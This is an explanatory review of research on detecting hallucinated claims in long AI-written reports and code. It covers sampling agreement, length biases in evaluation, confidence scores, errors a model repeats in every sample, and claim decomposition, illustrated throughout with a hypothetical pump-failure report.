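Scoring each claim separately ignores that a model writes a long answer in order, and each sentence has to fit the ones before it. One early mistake can therefore produce a series of errors that are consistent with each other. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. The model described an Irish architect with a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 claims in the answer were wrong.

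Three of five samples supported the claim that Byrne was an architect, which gave it an entailment score of 0.6. The samples agreed because they had started from the same false premise. But when the researchers asked the model separately for Byrne's profession, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

Their method, called IUQ, uses such questions to score how faithful each claim is to what the model says elsewhere. The model answers up to three questions about the claim, then estimates what percentage of the text up to and including that claim its answers contradict. Faithfulness F is 1 minus the average contradiction. For the claim about Byrne's profession, the contradictions were 0.5, 1 and 1, so F was about 0.17. The method then carries part of the penalty forward to later claims:

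W(c_i) = Σ (1 − F(c_j)) e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over j = 1 to i.

The parameter λ controls how quickly the penalty from one claim fades over later claims. If the penalty halves with each claim, Byrne's second claim, which had an F of 0.40, would get its own penalty of 0.60 plus half of the first claim's 0.83, or about 1.02. The final score combines this penalty with the agreement between samples.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on 50 biographies and 50 other topics. They tested its parts separately on four models. On the biographies, agreement between samples alone had an average AUROC of 0.825. Adding questions that asked about claims out of context raised this to 0.849, and carrying penalties forward raised it to 0.856. The corresponding figures on the other topics were 0.717, 0.733 and 0.738, so most of the gain came from the questions. Letting penalties build up without fading gave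 worse results than not carrying them forward.

Another experiment provides better evidence that earlier text matters. Fan and colleagues compared the model's fresh answers with the claims after the one in question, instead of the claims before it. AUROC fell by 1 to 3.5 points for every model on the biographies, and it also fell for five of the six models on the other topics. We would expect this if models invent details to fit what they have already written.

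An early error can affect more text in a long technical report. If a pump report begins by wrongly treating pressure spikes as the main cause of failure, later sections on maintenance and cost may build on that claim. A reviewer might then mistake the repetition for evidence.

### Does detection get worse as answers grow?

Sampling checks probably do worse on longer text, because samples may choose different details, NLI models struggle with long passages, and early errors can spread. But few of these experiments measured detection at different lengths. Bouchard and colleagues report averages over all their answers. Fan and colleagues plot faithfulness by a claim's position in the answer, but not how well their method finds wrong claims at each position.

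The most relevant comparison is in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), which tested 46 uncertainty scores on three small, older models. The researchers took answers based on supplied documents, in which people had marked any unsupported passages in the answers, and sorted them into five groups by length. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with an unsupported passage rose from 27 percent in the shortest group to 85 percent in the longest.

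The longest answers contained far more errors, but Agnimo and colleagues found no consistent relationship between answer length and detection performance. On Mistral 7B, two scores based on word probabilities had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 across all five length groups. On both Llama models, the same scores were close to guessing or worse. A score based on the model's internal attention improved with length on Llama 2 13B, from 0.50 to 0.77, but not on Mistral. However, the answers averaged only about 194 tokens, and the scores only had to identify answers containing an unsupported passage, not locate the passage.

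*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that two detection methods performed worse on the longest outputs. One method reads a model's internal activity and the other uses a separate language model as a judge, so neither compares samples. When the outputs were split into quarters by length, the first method's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each quarter, but it was 0.865 in the longest tenth. The judge's AUROC was between 0.894 and 0.968 in the quarters and 0.803 in the longest tenth. The longest tenth contained only 31 outputs, so the drop could be due to chance, and the cutoff for that group was only 292 characters, or around 50 words.

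This is limited evidence about a 3,000-word report. A better experiment would have a model write about the same subjects in 100, 1,000 and 3,000 words, then measure how well sampling detects errors in the claims that appear at all three lengths. That would separate the effect of length from the tendency of longer answers to include more obscure details.

### How length can distort the test

Length also complicates the scoring of whole answers, because longer answers tend to make more claims and so are more likely to contain at least one error. A program that only counted words could therefore rank answers by their risk of error quite well.

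In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI-written descriptions of chest X-rays, descriptions with an invented finding or other hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for the rest. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.782 for predicting which descriptions contained hallucinations, but only 0.449, slightly worse than guessing, on narrow questions with short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. A word count may help an organisation choose which reports to read, but it doesn't identify which claims an expert should check.

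A second problem arises if the method for judging correctness also depends on answer length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* how this can make a poor uncertainty score look good. One common score is the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12. The longer answer looks less certain even though its tokens are just as probable.

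Some automatic judges also penalise longer answers. One of them, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. If the reference is "George Orwell" and the model writes "The novel was written by George Orwell", the answer contains both reference words, but they make up only two of its seven words. The usual formula combines these two proportions (2/2 and 2/7) into a score of 0.44. Researchers often count anything below 0.5 as wrong, so this correct answer would be marked wrong because it is a full sentence.

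A judge that marks correct long answers as incorrect can inflate the AUROC of an uncertainty score based only on length. Suppose there are four answers, one for each combination of short or long and right or wrong, and the score assigns higher uncertainty to the long ones. With accurate labels, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. If the judge marks the long correct answer as incorrect, the AUROC rises to 0.83.

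Santilli and colleagues prove that a bias shared by an uncertainty score and the method of judging correctness systematically distorts AUROC, while unrelated judging mistakes only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of judging correctness, on four datasets and four models. Answer length did well as an uncertainty score when the judging method compared words or measured similarity of meaning, but came last when language models judged the answers. The language models also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. The tests used answers to short questions, but the same problem could affect any test in which the judge's mistakes depend on length.

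Researchers can control for length by comparing answers that are about equally long. In the study by Agnimo and colleagues, length was the best score for Llama 2 13B, with an AUROC of 0.75. Within groups of similar length, its AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. The probability-based scores that worked for Mistral still worked within these groups, so they must depend on something besides length.

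*The First Token Knows* (2026) measured a model's confidence from the first token of a short answer and found that confidence was lower for longer answers. Wrong answers also tended to be longer, and on one set of questions the relationship almost disappeared after controlling for correctness. On another set, the correlations for two of the three models shrank only from −0.23 and −0.25 to −0.18 and −0.17. For those models, confidence was lower for longer answers even when they were equally likely to be correct.

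Tests that score single claims avoid most of these problems, because claims are all about the same length and one error doesn't make a whole long answer count as wrong. Bouchard and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both calculated their AUROCs this way, using a language model to compare claims with reference articles. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash was grading its own claims along with those of other models, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims from each of four models. Its grades matched Gemini's on 89 to 92 percent of them.

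### Comparing what programs do

Researchers can compare code more strictly because they can run it. Two programs may look different and behave identically, or differ by one character and give different results. Researchers can therefore ask a model for several programs, run them on the same inputs, and group the ones that produce the same outputs.

Suppose the water company asks for ten versions of a function that assigns each pump failure to a date. For a failure at 23:30, six versions return that day's date and four return the next day's. Even without knowing the correct date, a reviewer can tell that at least some of the versions are wrong or that the instructions don't specify a time zone. This comparison could expose the time-zone bug in the pump script, as long as the inputs include a failure near midnight.

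Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this idea into a measure called incoherence, which is the chance that two programs sampled for the same task give different outputs on a random input. If the task has one correct output for each input, two programs that disagree can't both be right. The chance of disagreement is therefore at most the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong:

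incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

If programs disagree 20 percent of the time, they must be wrong at least 10 percent of the time on average. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because ten programs with the same bug have an incoherence (rate of disagreement) of zero.

The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of Python problems, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164 tasks). For each task, they sampled ten programs and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the examples that came with the task. They used reference solutions only to check how well the method worked.

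| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with wrong outputs that disagreement revealed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error over all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error where the programs always agreed | 19% | 5% |

Agreement between samples was evidence of correctness but far from proof. On MBPP, the error rate fell by only about a third when all the sampled programs agreed.

With GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task revealed 40 percent of the tasks the model got wrong, comparing ten revealed 72 percent, and comparing 50 revealed 81 percent. Ten programs cost about two cents per task, and 50 cost about ten cents. Making the model's choices more random raised detection on MBPP from 54 to 81 percent, while adding more test inputs made little difference. None of these changes can reveal a mistake that the model makes in every sample.

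Valentin and colleagues say their method never produces false positives, but this applies to tasks, not individual programs. Suppose nine of ten sampled programs are correct and the tenth is wrong. The method rightly reports that the model sometimes fails at the task, but a user who has one of the nine correct programs gets a warning about correct code. Keeping only the largest group of programs that agree would avoid this false alarm, but it would throw out the correct programs if the most common answer were wrong.

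The guarantee also depends on a precisely defined task. If the instructions don't specify how to round a number or order tied results, two reasonable programs may produce different outputs. Benchmarks treat one reference solution as correct, so they count a different reasonable choice as an error. In everyday use, the same difference would be a false alarm about the code, though it might usefully show that the instructions were unclear.

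Comparing the text of programs seems to work much less well than running them. In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, on MBPP programs written jointly by several AI agents. Its AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.48 in four combinations of models and team designs, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their own method, which combines the agents' confidence over the whole discussion, scored between 0.57 and 0.65. These figures aren't directly comparable with the detection rates from Valentin and colleagues, who used single models and a different measure, but they suggest that a method that works for facts in prose can fail on code, even for short functions.

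Larger programs are harder to compare by behaviour. The tasks in MBPP and HumanEval each ask for a single function, and Valentin and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to more complex programs. They told the models each function's name and inputs, so every sample could run on the same tests. Two versions of a multi-file program may divide the work differently and share no internal functions. They may also depend on a database or an outside service, which the tester would have to reset before each run.

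Comparing the final outputs may still be possible, but longer programs are very likely to disagree somewhere. If a program has 20 parts and two versions of each part have an independent 5 percent chance of behaving differently, 64 percent of pairs of programs will differ in at least one part. A warning that applies to most programs doesn't help a reviewer choose which ones to read. Defining the inputs and outputs of each part in advance and testing the parts separately would be more useful. For the pump script, that could mean asking for several versions of the function that matches failures to pressure spikes and running them all on the same two years of records.

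## Confidence in single claims, and errors a model repeats every time

Measuring a model's confidence in each claim requires only one output, so for a long program or report it takes much less compute than generating and comparing several. It might also catch errors that comparing samples can't, since a model may repeat a wrong claim in every sample and still assign it low confidence.

### Three ways to score a claim

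One claim in the pump report is that the maker's warranty covers the bearings. The simplest way to score this claim is to have the model state its confidence as a number while it writes, such as "85 percent confident" after the sentence.

A user can also ask the model whether the claim is true after the report is finished. Researchers call the resulting score P(True). Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave the model a question and its own answer, and asked it to choose between A for true and B for false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "A". Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so Meyer and colleagues had the model write the probability as a number in a second reply. They also call this number P(True).

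The second reading comes from the same model, which may accept its own mistakes too readily. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, six models judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written each one. A judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had written itself, even after the analysis adjusted for judges that accept more answers overall and for errors that all judges tend to accept.

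The third method uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens as it wrote them. It needs no extra calls, and a user can multiply the probabilities, average them or take the lowest. But the probabilities depend on the wording as well as the facts. If the model could equally well have written "includes the bearings" instead of "covers the bearings", the word "covers" gets a probability of about a half, although the two phrases mean the same thing. The model may also have given the figure of 412 days a high probability because the figure was in the log it read, even though it attached the figure to the wrong pump.

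### Why token scores depend on length

Multiplying the probabilities makes longer text look less certain, as in the earlier example of whole answers. The usual remedy is perplexity, which averages over the n tokens:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Lower perplexity means higher confidence. But averaging can create a bias in the other direction, for example when one token in a claim, a price, has a probability of 0.3 and every other token has a probability of 0.98.

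| Score | Claim of 5 tokens | Claim of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Perplexity | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| Lowest probability | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The model's uncertainty about the price is the same in both versions. The product of the token probabilities makes the longer claim look less certain, while perplexity makes it look more certain because it averages the doubtful token with the easy ones. Using the lowest token probability avoids the problem here, but a long claim has more chances to contain an unusual word, which can also have a low probability.

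In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found both biases in real outputs. They had Llama 3.1 8B translate sentences, solve school maths problems and summarise news articles. As outputs got longer, the probability of the whole sequence fell, while perplexity and the average uncertainty per token suggested growing confidence.

The correction fits a straight line to uncertainty against length and keeps only the differences from that line. This suits translation, where quality hardly changed with length. But in the maths problems, longer solutions were more often wrong, so removing the whole trend would also remove useful information. For such tasks, the method uses examples of known quality to estimate how quality changes with length, then adds that part of the trend back. To rank long reports this way, a company would need a set of reports that someone had already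 checked.

### Strong results on trivia, and five wrong claims in biographies

Meyer and colleagues compared stated confidence, P(True) and sampling in September 2026, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered the same 100 trivia questions and stated its confidence with each answer. The researchers then asked for P(True) and drew three more answers to see how many matched the first. They dropped one question with a disputed answer. DeepSeek got nine of the remaining 99 wrong, and Sonnet got eight.

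| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

These results are very good for a number that takes almost no computation to produce. Sampling did much worse, partly because three samples allow only four possible scores, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. Adding sample agreement to stated confidence gave no reliable benefit.

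A more basic problem with sampling was that the models sometimes repeated an error every time. All three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, so a check that flags only disagreement could find at most five of DeepSeek's errors and six of Sonnet's. One of the repeated errors named the wrong boxer, and another gave the wrong origin for the ambulance. More samples might expose some of these repeated errors. A wrong answer that a model gives 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of appearing in all three samples, but only a 4 percent chance of appearing in all 15.

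The researchers had to correct the answer key before they could trust these results. They checked every answer that had been automatically marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. A right answer marked wrong looks like an overconfident error, so a handful of bad labels can make a good confidence score look poor.

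For longer text, the researchers had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for every claim. Sonnet compared the 100 claims with Wikipedia, and the researchers checked the 20 it marked as contradicted, overturning 15 of those verdicts. That left 83 claims supported, five contradicted, and 12 that the article neither supported nor contradicted.

Mean confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones. Despite this small gap, the AUROC was 0.884, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An expert who checked the claims in order of confidence, lowest first, would have reached most of the errors early. But a reader who saw "83 percent" beside a claim would probably not have doubted it, and one of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90.

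Five errors are too few to say how well this works on long text. Each one accounts for a fifth of the AUROC, so moving one error from the most suspicious end of the list to the least would lower the result by 0.2. The researchers didn't recheck the claims that Sonnet had called supported, so they may have missed some errors. Five short claims about a person are also very different from a 3,000-word report.

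### Different wording, different confidence

A cutoff on stated confidence is only useful if the number is stable. Meyer and colleagues kept the trivia answers fixed and asked for confidence again in two other ways. They asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and separately for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from 1.

Rewording the question moved the scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Depending on the model and the prompt, four to nine of the 99 answers (4 to 9 percent) crossed a cutoff of 0.8, about as many as the models got wrong. At the same rates, rewording alone would move 6 to 14 of the 150 claims in the pump report on or off the expert's list.

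One version of the new wording raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, but both versions lowered Sonnet's, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. Some of Sonnet's changes may have come from randomness in its replies, which the researchers couldn't switch off.

### Finding the wrong claims within one output

A high AUROC can also overstate how much confidence scores help an expert check a single report. Suppose a model writes two reports with ten claims each. It gives every claim in the first a confidence of 0.9, and one is wrong. It gives every claim in the second 0.6, and nine are wrong. If we pool all 20 claims, the AUROC is 0.90, because most wrong claims have the lower score. Within either report it is 0.5, because every claim has the same score, so the scores don't help the expert decide which claims to check.

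*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures both kinds of AUROC on more than 50 models. The tasks include multiplying two matrices, predicting a program's output and writing out the matching strand of a DNA sequence. Each has a long answer with only one correct version, so a program can mark every item and no person or model has to judge what is true.

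Within single outputs, many models' confidence scores had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7 for individual items, such as one number in a matrix. Scores for whole lines, pooled over outputs, did noticeably better. Scores from token probabilities also beat stated confidence on these tasks. A technical report contains both trivia-like claims and long calculations, and stated confidence may suit the trivia-like claims better. A model can be broadly familiar or unfamiliar with a subject, whereas any one number in a long calculation might be wrong.

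Accuracy fell as the outputs got longer. In the DNA task, the researchers changed earlier parts of a model's answer and had it write the next item again. Adding errors to the earlier text lowered accuracy on the next item by more than correcting existing errors raised it. Length also lowered accuracy independently, but 95 percent of that drop had occurred by about the 67th item. If reports behave similarly, the accuracy of a claim may depend more on how many mistakes come before it than on how far into the report it appears.

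Asking models to reason step by step, or using models trained to do so, made answers far more accurate but confidence scores less useful. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 78 percent and AUROC fell by 23 percent, which would lower an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.58. A user may still prefer the reasoning model because it makes fewer errors, but its confidence scores are less helpful for finding the errors that remain.

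Some evidence suggests that token scores keep working in much longer text. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an automatic checker to find contradictions. For two Qwen3 models, the average uncertainty per token was 12 and 19 percent higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. The difference is encouraging but doesn't show how many contradictions a cutoff would catch, or how many sound passages have equally high uncertainty. The checker also found only 55 percent of the planted contradictions in a test, so the comparison leaves out many errors.

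### Training models to rate their own claims

Developers can train a model to give better scores. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. One version of the training rewards each sentence according to

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c),

where c is the stated confidence and f is how accurate a fact-checking model judges the sentence to be, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A false sentence (f = 0) with a confidence of 0.9 scores −2.30, while the same sentence at 0.5 scores −0.69. The formula also gives the model no reason to exaggerate. If 70 percent of its sentences of some kind are true, stating 0.7 earns −0.61 on average and stating 0.9 earns −0.76.

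A second, preference-based version of the training shows the model the same sentences with accurate scores and with random wrong ones, and trains it to prefer the accurate set. The table gives results for Llama on biographies. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rank the sentences perfectly by accuracy. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points.

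| Method | Rank correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting for a number, no training | 0.11 | 25.3 |
| P(True), no training | 0.17 | 28.6 |
| LUQ, which compares samples | 0.64 | 29.5 |
| LoVeC, trained with the reward above | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| LoVeC, trained on preferences | 0.66 | 7.3 |

Without training, this small model's stated confidence was nearly useless, unlike that of DeepSeek and Sonnet on trivia. With training, it was slightly better than sampling at ranking sentences by reliability and far better at stating confidence that matched its actual accuracy. It was also about 20 times faster than LUQ, so speed is the main gain for a company that only wants to know which sentences to read first.

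Combining LoVeC with LUQ raised the rank correlation by about five points on average, so the two methods must make some of their errors on different sentences, even though both depend on the same model. The researchers tested only factual claims and left code for future work.

*Think Through Uncertainty* presents CURE, a method that trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each before it writes the final answer. The training first teaches the format, then corrects the confidences without changing the claims, and finally rewards correct claims. In the last stage, each correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 0.6, so the model's expected reward is higher if it leaves out any claim with less than a 60 percent chance of being right.

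With Llama 3.1 8B, CURE raised the AUROC on FactBench, a set of everyday questions, from 0.541 for the untrained model's token probabilities to 0.667. The paper's headline gain of 16 percent is the relative improvement over LitCab, an earlier calibration method that scored 0.575. On biographies, CURE's AUROC was 0.676, slightly below the untrained model's 0.691.

CURE did more to prevent errors than to help anyone find the ones that remained. It raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 45.7 to 65.9 percent, while a competing method that trains only for correctness reached 47.1 percent. A user can also set a confidence cutoff and have the model drop every claim below it, but that risks turning wrong claims into omissions.

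The researchers also tried rewarding correctness and good calibration at the same time. As the model improved, most of its claims were right, so high confidence was nearly always rewarded. About 95 percent of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Developers who train for accuracy could therefore make the confidence scores less informative without noticing, unless they measure accuracy and calibration separately.

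### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan and colleagues studied self-consistent errors. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and drew 15 more with some randomness. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They then tested how well several scores separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, in a separate comparison, from errors that varied between samples.

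The table shows the range of AUROCs over four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model) and two sets of short questions, one on trivia and one on science.

| Score | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
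| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, had been the best of the scores that need no training, but it did no better than guessing on these errors. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected errors on which the sampled answers agreed. The AUROC could even fall below 0.5, because the samples vary for a few correct answers. For example, if every error and 90 percent of the correct answers have an entropy of zero, the ties count as half and the AUROC is 0.45.

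The declines in the other scores are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee them. When a model repeats a wrong answer 15 times, it also tends to give that answer a high token probability and to call it true when asked. P(True) did better than sampling on these repeated errors, but much worse than it did on errors that vary. A company that replaced sampling with P(True) would catch some of the repeated errors that sampling misses, but still miss many of them.

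These errors also become a larger share of the total as models improve. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. All of this evidence comes from short questions and from models that were current in 2025 or earlier.

More recent evidence suggests that reasoning makes the problem worse for the errors that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, which made it possible to compare each model with itself. Each model answered every question eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical:

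C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular answer a. If four of five wrong answers are the same, C is 12/20, or 0.6.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of maths and science questions. On one set of maths problems, C rose from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger model. The reasoning version got fewer questions wrong, and those may have been harder, but C was also higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons limited to questions on which both versions made errors. Token probabilities were also unreliable. For the smaller model, final answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on.

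Reasoning also reduced the number of questions that a model mostly got wrong, by a factor of 2.7 on average. A user who turns it on should expect fewer errors, but should also expect a larger share of them to pass a sampling check.

For long text, the most relevant evidence concerns errors that follow other errors. Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long answers against the web in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. For the largest Qwen3 model on one set of questions, the estimated rate of unsupported claims rose from about 11 percent at the start of an answer to about 28 percent at the end. In four smaller Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first claims.

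Sampling might therefore flag the first error in a series and miss the later ones built on it. That would still be useful if the expert then checks everything that depends on the first error. But Chakrabarti compared unsupported claims only with each other. To know how many of them sampling would miss, we would also need the scores of the correct claims around them.

### What a second model adds

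A second model may catch a mistake that the first always makes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This is partly because Llama is larger, and a larger model may answer more of the questions correctly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which compares AI reviews, also reports less overlap between the findings of different models than between those of two sessions of the same model.

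Tan and colleagues used the difference by giving the question and the first model's answer to a second model. They trained a small classifier to predict errors from the second model's internal states as it read the answer, then combined its score with that of a similar classifier for the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score.

This raised the AUROC on repeated errors by 0.05 to 0.10 for classifiers trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little. With a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family as the first, the best λ was 1, so the first model's internal states added nothing.

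The method needs access to internal states and answers already marked right or wrong, so most people who buy AI reports couldn't use it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a simpler option that measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer. It needs the second model's token probabilities, but no marked answers or extra samples.

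### Which check can catch which error

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them and whether it gives them high token probabilities. The four resulting types are drift, entrenched, confabulation and knotted.

| | Answer changes between samples | Same answer in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: sampling or a judge can catch it | Entrenched: only a judge can catch it |
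| Low token probability | Confabulation: sampling, token scores or a judge can catch it | Knotted: token scores or a judge can catch it |

The judge is a language model that reads the answer and rates whether it is correct. It can catch entrenched errors only if it hasn't learned the same mistake, so Chauhan recommends using a judge from a different company. The warranty error from the outdated brochure would probably count as entrenched, but the expert could still catch it, because a person's knowledge doesn't come from the model's training data.

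Part of the grid is true by definition. It defines entrenched errors as those with high agreement and high token probability, so checks that measure only those two things must miss them. The grid also covers only what a user can see from outside the model. It therefore omits the internal states that Tan and colleagues examined, which carried some information about repeated errors.

Chauhan tested the less obvious predictions on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using four sets of short questions. One test compared sampling with a judge on questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The two methods disagreed on 29 percent of Llama's wrong answers. In 72 percent of those cases, Llama had repeated its answer, so sampling missed the error and the judge caught it. About 21 percent of all Llama's wrong answers were therefore caught only by the judge, and about 8 percent only by sampling.

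In another test, the models answered questions that have no known answer. The grid predicts that confidently invented answers like these will be entrenched, and between 62 and 72 percent were. For GPT-4o and Gemini, however, the measure of agreement gave every response the same score. Only the token probabilities could distinguish their responses, so the result supports only half of the prediction.

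All three checks failed on these questions. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores Chauhan tried did worse than guessing, and the AUROC of P(True) was 0.331, compared with 0.675 on ordinary trivia. A judge can't identify an answer as invented if it doesn't detect that the question has no answer. The equivalent in a technical report might be a precise cause given for a pump failure that the records can't explain. Chauhan suggests screening out such questions before the model answers them, which is harder when the model chooses what to explain.

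Even on ordinary trivia, the best result of any method for GPT-4o was 0.675, far below the scores of over 0.9 that Meyer and colleagues reported. The newer models in their study may be better at judging their own answers. Meyer and colleagues also corrected the answer key, which raised the scores. We can't predict how many errors a check will catch just from knowing which type it can catch in principle.

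Chauhan has not tested the grid on long outputs. The proposed extension would assign each claim to a cell based on the share of samples that support it and the probabilities of the words that express it. One report could then contain errors of all four types and need more than one kind of check. The extension would face the familiar problem of matching claims between samples, and it would also need a rule for which word probabilities represent a claim that the model could have phrased in many ways.

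## Whether splitting an output into claims finds more errors

Most of the checks described so far score one claim at a time, so a program first has to split the report into claims. This step affects which errors the check can find, because a bad split can hide an error and some errors don't belong to any single claim.

### From a sentence to a list of claims

The usual procedure, called decompose-then-verify, has five steps:

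1. Split the text into short claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "they" with a name.
3. Find evidence about each claim on the web, in a reference work or in the company's own files.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole text or a list of claims to review.

This procedure uses outside evidence, so it can catch errors that a model repeats in every sample. For example, the maker's current warranty would contradict the pump report's claim about the bearings even if the model made that claim every time.

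Suppose the pump report contains this sentence: "Type A pumps, whose seals the maker redesigned in 2019, run 412 days between failures, so an annual service will prevent most failures." The table shows a good way and a bad way to split it.

| Good split | Bad split |
|---|---|
| The maker redesigned the seals of type A pumps in 2019 | The maker redesigned the seals |
| The company's type A pumps run an average of 412 days between failures | They run 412 days between failures |
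| Because type A pumps average 412 days between failures, an annual service will prevent most of their failures | An annual service will prevent most failures |
| | Type A pumps have seals |

The second claim is wrong, because 412 days is the figure for type B. A checker given the bad split could find 412 in the log and approve the claim, since "they" could refer to any pumps. The bad split also removes the reason from the third claim and adds a fourth that nobody needs to check.

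The procedure became popular after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it to measure the accuracy of AI-written biographies. The score of a text y is

f(y) = (number of claims in y that the source supports) / (number of claims in y),

where the source is a reference work such as Wikipedia. The biographies were only 110 to 155 words long on average, depending on the system, but contained 26 to 41 facts. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on the sentence would have been partly wrong.

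Min and colleagues also automated the score and reported an error rate below 2 percent. That rate applies to the overall score, not to the individual verdicts. If a checker approves five wrong claims and rejects five correct ones, the score is exactly right, but an expert who relies on the verdicts will miss five errors.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, which uses web searches instead of a fixed source. SAFE agreed with paid human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts and cost less than a twentieth as much as they did. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If that sample is typical, SAFE was right and the annotators were wrong on about 21 percent of all the facts. SAFE was wrong on about 7 percent, plus any facts where it and the annotators gave the same wrong verdict.

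### Are the verdicts more accurate?

Splitting an output into claims makes errors easier to locate and therefore to correct. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, built a system that checks each claim in an answer against the page it cites. The system can correct one page number or remove one claim without changing the rest of the answer. On a test set with many planted errors, it raised the share of correct citations from 34 percent to between 87 and 90 percent and kept about 92 percent of the correct claims.

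It is less clear that splitting helps a checker detect errors it would otherwise miss. When Bouchard and colleagues compared samples, claim-level scores usually beat sentence-level ones, but results are mixed when the checker can consult a document. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims further, usually into two to four facts each, and counted a claim as supported only if the document supported every fact. This barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, helped some smaller specialised checkers and hurt others, and made checking two to four times as expensive.

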